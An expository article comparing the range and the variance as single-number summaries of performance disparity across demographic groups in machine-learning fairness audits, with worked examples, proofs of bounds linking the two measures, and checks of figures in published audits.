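# Range and variance as summaries of disparity across demographic groups in model outputs

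## What does a fairness audit summarise, and why in one number?

A fairness audit checks whether a machine-learning model works equally well for different groups. The auditor divides the people in a test set by some characteristic, such as age or religion, measures the model's performance on each group, and compares the results. When there are more than two groups, auditors often summarise the disparity in a single number. Two common choices are the range, which is the highest group result minus the lowest, and the variance, which reflects how far all the group results lie from their average. Which of two models looks fairer can depend on which measure the auditor uses.

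### The steps of an audit

*Performing a Fairness Assessment*, a guide to Microsoft's open-source Python package Fairlearn, divides an assessment into four steps: identifying the possible harms, identifying the groups that might suffer them, quantifying the harms, and comparing them across groups.

A fairness audit starts by identifying possible harms, because they determine what is worth measuring. A hiring model can screen out qualified applicants, which is an allocation harm because it withholds an opportunity. A speech-to-text system can transcribe some people's speech badly, which is a quality-of-service harm.

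The auditor then picks an attribute, which is a characteristic used to divide people into groups. Race, gender and age are common choices, but the system's use may suggest others, such as regional dialect for a speech system. Auditors can also combine attributes, for example to compare Black women with white women, Black men and white men. The number of groups then grows quickly. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) audited an income classifier across five racial groups and eight age groups, which made 40 groups when combined.

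The auditor next computes a quantity called the base metric separately for each group. For the hiring model, it could be the false negative rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the model rejects. For speech-to-text, it is usually the word error rate, the number of mistakes in a transcript divided by the number of words. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, cites findings of much higher word error rates for speakers of African American English than for speakers of "standard" varieties. The base metric's result for a group is called that group's value, and the later steps all use the full set of group values.

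The Fairlearn guide works through a toy example with 18 people in three groups, a, b and c. One of its metrics is the true positive rate, the share of truly positive cases that the model labels positive. The rates for the three groups are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4.

A summary measure turns such a list into one number. Lum and colleagues call it a "meta-metric" because it is computed from other metrics. In the toy case, the range is 0.6 minus 0.4, or 0.2. But Fairlearn can also compare each group with the whole test set instead of with the other groups. The true positive rate for all 18 people is 0.5, and the largest gap between any group's rate and this overall rate is 0.1, so the reported difference falls to 0.1 with no change in the model or the data.

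Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration*, separate the choices that go into a measure like this. An auditor chooses which groups to compare, a base metric, a way to compare two group values (such as subtraction or division), and a way to reduce many comparisons to one value. For the range, the auditor compares every pair of groups by taking the absolute difference between their values, called the pairwise gap, and keeps the largest gap. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos designed their framework so that auditors could change one choice and keep the rest, for instance by applying a reduction devised for classifiers to recommender systems.

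A summary measure can be computed for any division of people into groups, so the auditor has to explain why the result matters. Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, tested a face-recognition model on photographs that had no demographic labels, so he grouped people by the first letter of their names. Accuracy was 90% for A to F, 88% for G to L, 85% for M to R and 83% for S to Z. The range is seven points, as large as many gaps that would worry an auditor if the groups were racial. Alsayed used the letters as stand-ins for demographic groups to study how the measures behave, and his figures are not evidence of demographic bias.

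### Why auditors want a single number

With two or three large groups, an auditor can read the group values directly. Lum and colleagues show how this becomes difficult with more groups. They imagine a practitioner choosing among three spam classifiers, and chart each model's accuracy by the age of the text's author, in 15 groups, and by the language of the text, in 40. The practitioner wants to know which model has the smallest disparities by age, whether any model's age disparities are acceptable, and whether a given model varies more by age or by language. These questions are hard to answer by looking at the 165 bars. Comparing the groups in pairs doesn't help either, since 15 age groups form 105 pairs and 40 languages form 780.

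Developers who train neural networks try many settings, and Lum and colleagues point out that they may be choosing among hundreds or thousands of models rather than three. That is too many to inspect a chart for each. A summary measure lets developers sort the models by disparity, set a limit on it, or plot it against overall accuracy.

A single number also makes shared reporting easier. Lee, Brooks and colleagues (2023) wrote *Towards a Consistent Measure of Model Bias* for teams building AI tools to raise mathematics achievement in low-income middle schools. The teams used different models and data, so Lee and colleagues asked all of them to report the "AUC Gap", the range across subgroups of a base metric, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). AUC measures how well a model's scores separate positive cases from negative ones, with 0.5 for random guessing and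 1 for perfect separation. Each team could compute its own gap and submit it without sharing any student data. Lee and colleagues also remark that a chart of subgroup values becomes overwhelming when it includes many combinations, the same difficulty as in the spam example.

Some uses require a single number. A training algorithm that reduces disparity needs one quantity to minimise, preferably one that changes smoothly as the model changes. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) lists the variance of the groups' losses (the error scores that training is meant to lower) among the measures its training method can use. The range is less suitable because its slope jumps whenever a different group becomes the one with the highest or lowest loss.

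A single number hides detail about individual groups. Lum and colleagues acknowledge that tables of group values are useful and important in their own right, and they warn that a small measured disparity does not guarantee a fair system. They still argue for summary measures because people who compare many groups across many models will use some shortcut, and should understand how it behaves.

### From two groups to three

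The choice of summary hardly matters when there are only two groups. If a model is right 90% of the time for one group and 80% for the other, the range is the gap between them, ten points. That gap captures everything about the two values except their level and which group is ahead. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is always half the gap, here five points, so both measures rank any set of models in the same order.

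FairBench's *Benchmarks*, part of the manual for a software library that Krasanakis and Papadopoulos introduced, shows this pattern. It compares two image classifiers, flac and badd, on a set of face photographs. Flac's positive rate, the share of cases it labels positive, has a range of 0.054 across groups and a standard deviation of 0.027. For badd, the figures are 0.096 and 0.048. In every column of the comparison, the standard deviation is half the range, up to rounding, so it adds no information to the range.

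If a third group joins the pair with accuracies of 90% and 80%, the range is ten points whether the third group's accuracy is 85% or 90%. In the second case, however, two groups share the highest accuracy and only one is below it. The variance differs between the two cases, and an auditor has to decide whether the third group's position within the range should count.

Much of the field put off this decision by studying only two groups, one "privileged" and one not. Lum and colleagues found that many papers did this to keep the theory manageable, and that most software available in 2022 could handle only two groups.

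### Measures of the extremes and measures of spread

Lum and colleagues collected the summary measures then in use for more than two groups and sorted them into two families. Measures of the extremes, which depend on the groups that stand out most, are the range, the ratio of the highest value to the lowest, and the largest distance of any one group from the average. Measures of spread, which use every group, include the variance, the mean absolute deviation (the average distance of the group values from their mean), and the generalised entropy index, which economists devised to measure income inequality.

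Of the measures in that list, only the plain variance had not been used to summarise group disparities in any paper or tool that Lum and colleagues found. They added it because the distortion that small groups cause in it can be calculated and subtracted.

Fairness software mostly summarises disparity using the extreme group values. Fairlearn's MetricFrame object stores the value for each group and can return the highest, the lowest, the difference between them and their ratio. It has no built-in method for the variance or standard deviation, so users must compute these from the table of group values. Lum and colleagues criticised Fairlearn for giving no indication of uncertainty, but it can now compute intervals for the difference and the ratio by repeatedly resampling the data. The package is still in active development, and piwheels' *fairlearn* page dates version 0.14.0 to June 7, 2026.

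The R package yardstick has the same default. Its function for demographic parity, the condition that a model gives positive predictions at the same rate in every group, subtracts the smallest group rate from the largest, as tidymodels' *demographic parity* explains. Users can replace that subtraction with any other function, and switching to a standard deviation takes a line or two of code.

Toolkits from two large companies, by contrast, include measures related to the variance. IBM's AIF360 offers a generalised entropy index computed between groups. At its default setting, the index equals half the squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), so it is closely related to the variance. The rest of the package reflects its origins in comparing two groups. AIF360's *scikit-learn-Compatible API Reference* uses the name "meta-metrics" for functions that take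 the difference or ratio between an unprivileged and a privileged group. The toolkit that LinkedIn (2020) released also has the generalised entropy index and the coefficient of variation, along with the Theil and Atkinson indices, two more inequality measures from economics.

FairBench prints range-based and variance-based summaries in one table. The example in FairBench's *Full reports* splits a test set by gender and race into ten groups. For accuracy, the range across groups is 0.041 and twice the standard deviation is 0.027. Doubling makes the two comparable, since twice the standard deviation equals the range when there are two groups. The smallest group contains one person, and its results are statistical noise, according to the manual.

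Other tools report a result for each group without summarising them all. Aequitas divides each group's value by that of a reference group and labels each result fair if the ratio is within limits the user sets, such as 0.8 to 1.25. TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators*, from Google, displays a bar for each group and its percentage difference from a baseline. The user has to judge the overall disparity by eye, much as in the spam example.

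Research papers also favour the range when they extend a two-group definition. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) replaces the difference between two groups with the largest difference between any pair of groups. *M$^2$FGB* (2025) presents maximum minus minimum as the general form of a disparity measure for multiple groups. However, it optimises the worst-group value, which is the result for the group the model serves least well, on the grounds that bringing groups closer together is not always an improvement.

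Measures of spread have become somewhat more common since 2022. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) divides the variance of the groups' average predictions by the variance of all predictions, giving a score from 0 to 1. Recommender research uses an especially wide mix of measures. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) computes five on the same group values: the range, the standard deviation, the average pairwise gap, the coefficient of variation and the Gini index (an inequality measure that is 0 when all groups have the same value). There is no agreed standard, so two audits that both report "disparity" may have measured different things.

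### Three models to compare

Suppose a company has to choose among three models, A, B and C, and its users fall into five groups of very unequal size. The base metric is accuracy. The figures are invented and have no sampling error, which is the chance difference between a group's measured value and its true value.

| Group | Share of users | Accuracy, model A | Accuracy, model B | Accuracy, model C |
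|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 94% | 93% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 88% | 93% | 80% |
| 3 | 10% | 88% | 88% | 80% |
| 4 | 5% | 88% | 83% | 80% |
| 5 | 5% | 82% | 83% | 80% |

Under model A, three groups do equally well, the largest group does better, and one small group does worse. Under model B, the two largest groups do well, the two smallest do badly, and the other is in between. Under model C, all five groups do equally badly, and worse than any group does under A or B.

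People who look at this table can reasonably disagree about which of the three models is fairest. Someone who cares most about the gap between the top and bottom groups will look at groups 1 and 5. Someone who cares how many groups are far from the average will also look at groups 2 and 4, where A and B differ by five points in opposite directions. If one summary measure ranks A as fairer than B and another ranks B as fairer than A, the result is a reversal, and the company cannot settle which is fairer by citing a single disparity figure, because the ranking depends on the measure.

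## How are the range and the variance calculated, and what does each one miss?

### Calculating both measures from the group values

The range and the variance start from the same list of group values. If there are K groups with values $y_1$ to $y_K$, the range is:

$$\text{range} = \max_k y_k - \min_k y_k$$

The variance takes three steps. The auditor averages the group values to get their mean, $\bar{y}$, then squares each group's distance from that mean, then averages the squares:

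$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(y_k-\bar{y})^2$$

Model A in the table above has accuracies of 94, 88, 88, 88 and 82, so its range is 94 − 82 = 12. Its mean is 88, and the differences from the mean are 6, 0, 0, 0 and −6. The squared differences add up to 72, and dividing by the five groups gives a variance of 14.4. Model B has accuracies of 93, 93, 88, 83 and 83, so its range is 10. Its mean is also 88, but the differences are 5, 5, 0, −5 and −5, whose squares add up to 100, so its variance is 20. B is fairer by the range, but A is fairer by the variance. Model C scores zero on both measures even though it is less accurate than A and B for every group, because neither formula depends on the overall level of accuracy.

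The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 3.79 points for A and 4.47 for B. The variance and the standard deviation always rank models the same way, because a larger variance has a larger square root, but the size of the relative difference depends on which one is used. B's variance is 39% higher than A's, while its standard deviation is only 18% higher.

The standard deviation is in percentage points, like the accuracies, while the variance is in squared percentage points, which have no everyday meaning. Even specialists mix up these units. *Measures of Health Disparity*, part of a US National Cancer Institute report, tracks lung cancer death rates across US regions using a variance that weights each region by its population. That variance rose from 7.1 in 1968 to 22.8 in 1998. The report gives the 1968 figure as "7.1 deaths per 100,000", but those are the units of the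 standard deviation, which rose from about 2.7 to 4.8. The variance more than tripled, while the standard deviation grew by 79%.

A measure's name doesn't reliably indicate which quantity an auditor has computed. For example, in their speech survey, Lin and colleagues define "variance-based" disparity with a formula that includes a square root, so it is a standard deviation.

Authors also differ on whether to divide by K or by K−1. Lin and colleagues use K, and Lum and colleagues use K−1, which would raise the variances of A and B to 18 and 25. *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* (2011) calls the K version the population variance and the K−1 version the sample variance, which statisticians use when they need an unbiased estimate. For an audit, the choice depends on what the groups represent. If five age bands cover all of a system's users, there is no larger set to estimate, and K is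 the natural divisor. There is a case for K−1 if 40 languages represent the hundreds that users might write in.

With a fixed set of K groups, dividing by K−1 instead of K multiplies every model's variance by the same factor, K/(K−1), so the ranking of models stays the same. The ranking of attributes can change, because the factor is 2 for two groups and only 1.03 for 40. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for one gender and 80% for the other, and its accuracy across 40 languages has a variance of 30 when dividing by K. The variance by gender is then 25, so language shows the larger disparity. Dividing by K−1 gives a variance of 50 for gender and about 31 for language, which reverses the order.

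### Calculating both measures from pairwise gaps

The range is the largest pairwise gap. The variance also has a pairwise form, although its usual formula compares groups only with the mean. It equals the sum of the squared gaps over all distinct pairs of groups, divided by K squared:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i<j}(y_i-y_j)^2$$

To prove this, let $d_i$ be group i's distance from the mean. The gap between groups i and j is $d_i - d_j$, since the mean cancels out, and its square is $d_i^2 + d_j^2 - 2d_id_j$. When this is summed over every ordered pair of groups, including each group with itself, the two squared terms each contribute K times the sum of the squared distances. The last term contributes nothing, because distances above the mean offset distances below it. The total is therefore 2K times the sum of the squared distances. This counts every distinct pair twice, so the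 sum over distinct pairs is K times the sum of the squared distances, and dividing that by K squared gives the variance. *Random forests with random projections of the output space* (2014) has a proof of the same identity for groups described by several numbers at once.

The K−1 version of the variance divides the sum of squared gaps between pairs of groups by K(K−1) instead of K squared, as a lemma in *Instrumental variables* (2024) establishes. Since K groups form K(K−1)/2 distinct pairs, this variance is half the mean squared gap.

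The five groups in the example form ten pairs. Under model A, three pairs have no gap, six have a gap of 6 points and one has a gap of 12. The squared gaps add up to 360, and dividing by 25 gives 14.4 again. Under model B, two pairs have no gap, four have a gap of 5 and four have a gap of 10. The squared gaps add up to 500, and dividing by 25 gives 20.

The pairwise form makes the reversal easier to understand. Model A has the largest single gap, 12 points, which accounts for 40% of its sum of squared gaps. Model B's largest gap is only 10 points, but it has four of them, and they account for 80% of a larger sum. The range depends only on the largest gap, while the variance also depends on how many large gaps there are.

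An auditor can also average the gaps without squaring them. The mean pairwise gap is 4.8 points for A and 6 for B, so, like the variance, it is larger for B. It is easy to explain as the expected difference between two groups picked at random. Lin and colleagues also describe a measure, the Sum of Group Error Differences, that adds up the gaps without averaging them, which would give 48 for A and 60 for B. The sum grows with the number of pairs even if the typical gap stays the same, so it is a poor way to compare an attribute with five groups to one with 40.

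*On Bessel's Correction* (2025) gives a formula for the mean squared gap across all pairs of values. It uses only the sum of the values and the sum of their squares, so with 40 languages it avoids 780 separate subtractions.

### Two readings of "variance over group pairs"

The phrase "variance over group pairs" can mean either the variance of the group values, which is a sum over pairs as shown above, or the variance of the pairwise gaps, which measures how much those gaps differ from one another. The names of published measures do little to show which one an author means. Lin and colleagues, for example, class "Sensitive-to-Sensitive Similarity Variance" as a standard deviation of group values, although its name suggests a comparison between pairs of groups.

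The variance of the gaps is a bad measure of disparity. With two groups there is only one gap, and the variance of a single number is zero, so a model that is 90% accurate for one group and 10% accurate for the other would get the best possible score.

The problem remains with more groups. The variance of the gaps equals the mean squared gap minus the square of the mean gap. For model A that is 36 minus 23.04, or 12.96, and for model B it is 50 minus 36, or 14. The variance of the group values ranks these two models in the same order, but the two orders can differ. For example, four groups with accuracies of 90, 90, 80 and 80 have a variance of 25, and four groups with accuracies of 90, 90, 90 and 80 have a variance of 18.75. The variance of the gaps reverses that order, at 22.2 for the first set and 25 for the second. It is lower for the first set because four of the six gaps are the same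 size, 10 points.

An auditor can check which version a piece of software computes by running it on two groups with unequal values. If the result is zero, the software is using the variance of the gaps.

### Largest, squared and absolute versions of one idea

Lin and colleagues treat the mean absolute deviation, the standard deviation and the range as three ways to combine a list of differences into a single number. The mean absolute deviation averages the absolute differences, the standard deviation takes the square root of the average squared difference, and the range takes the largest difference. Mathematicians call these rules L¹, L² and L^∞.

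The differences can be distances from the mean or gaps between pairs. Lin and colleagues use gaps for the range and distances from the mean for the other two rules. The table applies all three rules to both lists for models A and B.

| Combining rule | Distances from mean, A | Distances from mean, B | Pairwise gaps, A | Pairwise gaps, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size (L¹) | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
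| Root of average square (L²) | 3.79 | 4.47 | 6.0 | 7.07 |
| Largest (L^∞) | 6 | 5 | 12 | 10 |

The ranking depends on the combining rule, with A fairer in the first two rows and B fairer in the last. Using distances instead of gaps does not change the ranking.

An auditor could also average the cubes or fourth powers of the gaps and take the matching root. These rules fall between using squares and using the maximum, and higher powers put more weight on the largest gap. The ranking of models A and B by pairwise gaps flips only between the seventh and eighth powers. In this example, the standard deviation therefore behaves much more like a plain average than like the range, although people often describe squaring as a heavy penalty on outliers.

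Ghosh and Lum, with two co-authors, describe the same split as average-case versus worst-case measures. In *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) applied one measure of each kind to likes and retweets on 269 million tweets. The average-case measure was the mean absolute deviation across groups, and the worst-case measure was one minus the ratio of the lowest group average to the highest. For every day of 2021, they compared both with the inequality among individual users, ignoring demographics. The average-case measure followed individual inequality fairly closely, with rank correlations of up to 0.61 for single attributes and 0.78 for pairs of attributes combined. The worst-case measure followed it less closely. Because their correlations differed, the two measures must have ranked the days differently, so the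 choice between them affected which days looked more unequal than others.

### What happens when one group moves

Changing one group's value and recalculating a measure shows what the measure depends on. In model A, suppose accuracy for group 3 falls from 88% to 82%. Two groups now have the lowest accuracy instead of one, but the range is still 12, while the variance rises from 14.4 to 20.2. If groups 2 and 4 also fall to 82%, the range is still 12 and the variance reaches 23.0. An auditor who checked only the range would miss a six-point loss of accuracy for each of three of the five groups.

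*Measures of Health Disparity* likewise criticizes comparing the "best" group with the "worst" because the comparison uses no information about the other groups except that they fall in between.

The variance responds to every group, but more strongly to groups farther from the mean. In model A, a one-point loss for group 4, which is at the mean, raises the variance by 0.16. The same loss for group 5, which is 6 points below the mean, raises it by 2.56, or 16 times as much. For small changes, the effect is roughly proportional to the group's distance from the mean. Because the variance squares these distances, one group 6 points from the mean contributes as much as nine groups that are each 2 points from it.

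Whether large gaps should get this extra weight is a value judgement. *Measures of Health Disparity* defends the weighting for public health, where large absolute differences may deserve extra concern. The argument also applies to a system where a small accuracy gap is a nuisance but a large one makes the product unusable for some people. It is weaker where every additional error does about the same harm.

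Neither the range nor the variance shows whether an outlying group does better or worse than the others. If four groups have 94% accuracy and one has 82%, the range is 12 percentage points and the variance is 23.0. Both figures are the same if one group has 94% and four have 82%. An auditor needs the group values to tell whether the model serves one group poorly or favors it.

### One badly served group among many

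The variance averages over groups, so it can dilute a serious problem that affects only one of them. Suppose a model is 70% accurate for one group and 90% accurate for every other group. The table shows what happens as the number of groups increases.

| Number of groups | Range | Standard deviation | Mean pairwise gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10.0 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 6.0 | 4 |
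| 40 | 20 | 3.1 | 1 |

The worst-served group is 20 points behind in every row. If a company required a standard deviation below five points, the model would fail with ten groups and pass with 40, although that group would be no better off. The mean pairwise gap falls even faster, because most pairs don't include that group. Dividing by K−1 instead of K hardly helps, since it only raises the standard deviation with 40 groups from 3.1 to 3.2.

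The range, by contrast, doesn't show whether a model fails in one language or in half of them. If 20 of the 40 languages had 70% accuracy instead of only one, the range would still be 20 percentage points, while the standard deviation would rise from 3.1 to 10.

### The transfer principle

Economists faced a similar choice when they began to compare measures of income inequality. Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, proposed a test that became standard. If a richer person gives a poorer one less than the gap between their incomes, inequality goes down, so a good measure should fall, whichever two people are involved. Economists call this the transfer principle, or the Pigou–Dalton principle.

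The transfer principle can be applied to an audit by treating accuracy points as income. The groups don't have to actually exchange accuracy points. Debraj Ray stresses in his textbook chapter *Economic Inequality* that the principle only compares two distributions, one of which could be reached from the other by transfers.

Suppose five groups have accuracies of 94, 91, 88, 85 and 82. If three points move from the group at 91 to the group at 85, the result is model A, with three groups at 88. The groups are now closer together, so a measure of disparity should fall. The variance does fall, from 18 to 14.4, but the range stays at 12 because both groups in the transfer were between the extremes.

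The range can fail to reflect a transfer of accuracy even when it goes from a top group to a bottom group. In model B, two groups have the highest accuracy, 93, and two have the lowest, 83. Moving two points from one of the top groups to one of the bottom groups leaves the range at 10, because one group is still at 93 and another is still at 83. The variance drops from 20 to 13.6.

The variance passes the test in every case. If h points move from a group with value x to a group with a lower value z, the variance falls by 2h(x − z − h)/K, which is positive as long as h is smaller than the gap between the two groups. Dalton wrote that the standard deviation "passes our first test with distinction", and he also approved of the mean difference between pairs, which is the mean pairwise gap for incomes.

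He called the mean absolute deviation "a bad measure". A transfer between two people on the same side of the mean does not change it, as long as both stay on that side. His example was old age pensions for people on small incomes. If a tax on large incomes funded the pensions, the mean absolute deviation would fall, but if the money came from people just below the mean, it would not change. The same thing can happen in an audit. Accuracies of 96, 90, 88, 83 and 83 have a mean absolute deviation of 4. Moving three points from the best group to the second-best gives the accuracies of model B, whose mean absolute deviation is also 4. The range does reflect this improvement, falling from 13 to 10.

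Dalton did not test the range, but later economists examined it. Amartya Sen included the range divided by the mean among the measures in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). In *Extreme values, means, and inequality measurement*, Bossert, D'Ambrosio and Kamaga (2020) worked out which assumptions lead to the plain range. They point out that it satisfies a weaker form of the transfer principle, since a transfer from richer to poorer never raises the range but may leave it unchanged even though inequality has fallen.

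Bossert and colleagues also proved that the range is the only measure that satisfies a particular set of five conditions. Most of them are easy to accept, such as the condition that it shouldn't matter who has which income. The condition that most distinguishes the range from other measures is that adding people whose incomes fall within the existing extremes never increases inequality. Bossert and colleagues concede that this condition is controversial. An auditor who relies on the range accepts it too, which means accepting that any number of groups could be added with the same score as the lowest-scoring group without making the model less fair.

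The transfer principle does not determine whether model A or model B is fairer. Getting from B to A requires moving one point from a bottom group to a top group, which increases disparity, and five points from the other top group to the other bottom group, which reduces it. By the formula above, the first transfer raises the variance by 4.4 and the second lowers it by 10, so A is fairer by that measure. This ranking depends on how the variance weighs a loss for one group against a gain for another, which the principle does not specify. Ray makes the same point about incomes, noting that two measures can both satisfy the principle and still rank such a pair in opposite orders.

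Dalton also warned that the principle applies only when total income and the number of people are fixed. In an audit, that means it applies only to models with the same average across groups. Models A and B both average 88, but real models rarely have the same average, so the principle is more useful for choosing a measure than for choosing a model.

### The case for the range

The range is easy to understand, even without statistical training. A reader told that "the best-served group gets 12 points more accuracy than the worst-served" can immediately ask which two groups those are. The range may also match what people care about when they ask whether a system discriminates, since those who complain are usually in the worst-served group and compare their treatment with that of a group at the top.

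The range is also useful for setting a limit on disparity. If the range is below ten points, no two groups are more than ten points apart, however many groups there are. A limit on the standard deviation restricts the range only indirectly, and it allows a larger range as the number of groups grows. Lin and colleagues report that audits of speech recognition widely use the largest gap, which they describe as prioritizing worst-case equity over average performance.

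The range and the variance can both shrink without any improvement for the lowest-scoring group. For example, lowering model A's best group from 94% to 90% would cut the range from 12 to 8 percentage points and reduce the variance without helping anyone.

Another argument for using the range is that data may be incomplete. Bossert and colleagues suggest it when the income levels are reliable but the number of people at each level is not. An audit has a similar problem when its list of groups is somewhat arbitrary. If an auditor splits a middle group into two groups with the same accuracy, the range stays the same but the variance changes. However, the auditor must trust the highest and lowest values, because the range depends only on them.

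### The case for the variance

The variance uses every group's value, so it can distinguish models that have the same extremes but very different results in between. It satisfies the transfer principle and can be split into contributions from each group. In model A, groups 1 and 5 each account for half of the variance and the others for none, while in model B four groups account for a quarter each. An auditor can use these shares to decide which groups to investigate, but a group may have a large share because the model works unusually well for it.

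Lum and colleagues added the variance to their list because there is an exact formula for the average distortion that sampling error causes in it. They could not derive one for the range, so they studied its behaviour by simulation. They also point out that the variance corrected for this distortion is easy to explain and doesn't require special statistical software. Whether it is easy to explain is arguable, since a figure in squared percentage points needs more explaining than a range does, but reporting the standard deviation removes most of that difficulty.

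The choice between the range and the variance depends partly on what the auditor will do with the number. The range is the better safeguard for an emergency-call transcription service, where serving one dialect badly could lead to deaths, because the variance can shrink as the auditor adds more dialects. The variance is more useful to a developer comparing hundreds of versions of a model on the same set of groups, because many versions may have similar extremes but differ in how they treat the other groups.

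Some economists prefer to combine the two kinds of measure. *Some Considerations Relating to the Measurement and Mitigation of Inequality* (2025) distinguishes "across the board" indices, which use the whole distribution, from "tailender" indices, which focus on its ends. It proposes a composite, D = R + (1 − R)G. R is the gap between the highest income and the mean, as a share of the highest income. G is the Gini index, which is half the average gap between incomes as a share of the mean. The formula is for large populations, so applying it to the five groups gives only a rough idea of how it behaves. D is 0.084 for model A and 0.080 for model B, so B is fairer by the composite, as it is by the range. R accounts for about three-quarters of A's score and two-thirds of B's, so in this example the composite mostly reflects how far the best-served group is above the average.

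## When do the two measures disagree about which model is fairer?

Model B is fairer by range, at 10 points against 12 for model A, but model A is fairer by standard deviation, at 3.79 points against 4.47. The measures disagree because of the groups between the extremes. Model A's three middle groups are all at the mean of 88%, so they add nothing to the variance, while model B has two groups 5 points above its mean and two 5 points below.

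Moving A's middle groups apart removes the disagreement. If accuracy rose to 92% for group 2 and fell to 84% for group 4, A's range would still be 12 and its mean still 88, but its variance would be 20.8, just above B's 20. B would then be fairer by both measures.

### The limits on the standard deviation

The range restricts how large or small the standard deviation can be. For K groups with range R:

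$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{2K}} \;\le\; \text{standard deviation} \;\le\; \frac{R}{2}$$

Sharma (2017), in *Remark On Variance Bounds*, proves the lower limit on the variance of K groups with range R by separating the highest and lowest groups from the rest. The total variance is the weighted average of the variances of the two parts, plus a term for the distance between the parts' means. The two extreme groups are each R/2 from their own mean, so their variance is R²/4, and because they make up 2/K of the groups, they contribute R²/(2K) to the total. Nothing else in the sum can be negative, so the total variance is at least R²/(2K). It equals that amount when all the other groups lie midway between the extremes.

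The variance can be at most R²/4, where R is the range. Every group is within R/2 of the midpoint between the highest and lowest values, so the average squared distance from that midpoint is at most R²/4. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it can't be larger because the mean is the point that makes this average smallest. The variance equals R²/4 when half the groups are at each end of the range.

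An odd number of groups cannot split evenly between the two ends of the range, so the maximum standard deviation is slightly lower than for an even number. *On Improving the Composition Privacy Loss in Differential Privacy* (2024) proves that the standard deviation is then largest when one end has one more group than the other. The maximum is R√(K²−1)/(2K), which is 0.471R for three groups and 0.490R for five.

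*The Laguerre-Samuelson Inequality with Extensions and Applications in Statistics and Matrix Theory* (Jensen, 1999) credits the lower limit to Gyula Szőkefalvi-Nagy in 1918 and later extensions to Tiberiu Popoviciu in 1935. Szőkefalvi-Nagy was studying polynomials with only real roots, and statisticians derived equivalent results in the 1940s and 1950s. *Complementary upper bounds for fourth central moment with extensions and applications* (Sharma, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) states the two limits together, as Nagy's inequality and Popoviciu's inequality.

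Model A has the lowest standard deviation possible for five groups with a range of 12 points, which is 3.79. Model B is close to the highest possible for five groups with a range of 10 points, which is 4.90. The example therefore shows an unusually strong form of the disagreement.

### How much larger must a range be to settle the order?

Suppose one model has a larger range than another, and both have the same number of groups. A reversal requires the model with the larger range to have the smaller standard deviation. This is possible only if the lowest standard deviation that its range allows is below the highest that the other model's range allows. With an even number of groups, that means:

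$$\frac{R_{\text{larger}}}{\sqrt{2K}} < \frac{R_{\text{smaller}}}{2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{R_{\text{larger}}}{R_{\text{smaller}}} < \sqrt{\frac{K}{2}}$$

For odd K, the exact factor is √((K²−1)/(2K)), which is slightly smaller.

| Number of groups | Lowest standard deviation | Highest standard deviation | A reversal requires the larger range to be less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500R | 0.500R | (never possible) |
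| 3 | 0.408R | 0.471R | 1.15 times the smaller |
| 4 | 0.354R | 0.500R | 1.41 times the smaller |
| 5 | 0.316R | 0.490R | 1.55 times the smaller |
| 10 | 0.224R | 0.500R | 2.24 times the smaller |
| 40 | 0.112R | 0.500R | 4.47 times the smaller |

Model A's range is 1.2 times model B's, well under the limit of 1.55 for a reversal with five groups. With three groups, the same ranges could not produce a reversal, because model A's range of 12 would mean a standard deviation of at least 4.90 and model B's range of 10 would mean one of at most 4.71.

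With ten groups, one model can have twice the range of another and still have a smaller standard deviation. Suppose the first model is 95% accurate for one group, 75% for another and 85% for the other eight. Its range is 20 points and its standard deviation is 4.47. The second model is 90% accurate for five groups and 80% for the other five, so its range is 10 points and its standard deviation is 5. An auditor who saw only the ranges might think the second model was clearly fairer.

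The factors in the table also apply in reverse. If one five-group model's standard deviation is more than 1.55 times another's, its range must also be larger. An auditor who has only one of the two measures can therefore sometimes tell that the other measure would rank the models the same way.

A ratio below the limit makes a reversal possible, but it doesn't make one likely. The middle groups still have to be close together in one model and near the ends in the other. The limits assume that every group counts equally and that both models use the same groups. Weighting or merging groups can change a ranking by itself.

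Dividing by K−1 instead of K changes the limits but not the factors. In *Algebraic Inequalities for Measures of Dispersion*, Joarder and Laradji give the lower limit as R/√(2(K−1)) and the upper limit as (R/2)√(K/(K−1)). For two groups, both equal 0.707R.

### Checking published tables

Readers can use these limits to quickly check an audit that reports both measures. If the auditor divided by K, the standard deviation must be exactly half the range for two groups, between 0.408 and 0.471 times the range for three, and at most half the range for any number of groups. Rounding can push a correct figure slightly outside these limits, especially when the range is very small.

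In *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for music and film recommendations with and without mentioning a user's group, and used the similarity between the two lists as the group's value. They call the range of these values SNSR and the standard deviation SNSV, although the V stands for "variance". One attribute, body type, has only two groups, so its standard deviation should be half its range. This holds up to rounding in all six rows of their table, for example 0.0145 and 0.0289.

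*Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) tested job and news recommendations for users described as "him", "her" or "them". It reports 96 pairs of ranges and standard deviations for gender, all within the three-group limits after allowing for rounding. The two measures rank two of the prompts for the model Gemma in opposite orders, but the ranges are 0.167 and 0.173, less than 4% apart. The limits also show that one sentence in the paper swaps the names of the two measures, because the larger figure in each pair has to be the range.

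Some published figures fail the check. *FairEval* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, 2025) used the same two formulas to audit GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and in three places it reports a standard deviation that is clearly more than half the range. The largest discrepancy is for Gemini's music recommendations by age, with a range of 0.0138 and a standard deviation of 0.0114. No set of group values could produce both figures, whether the variance formula divides by K or by K−1.

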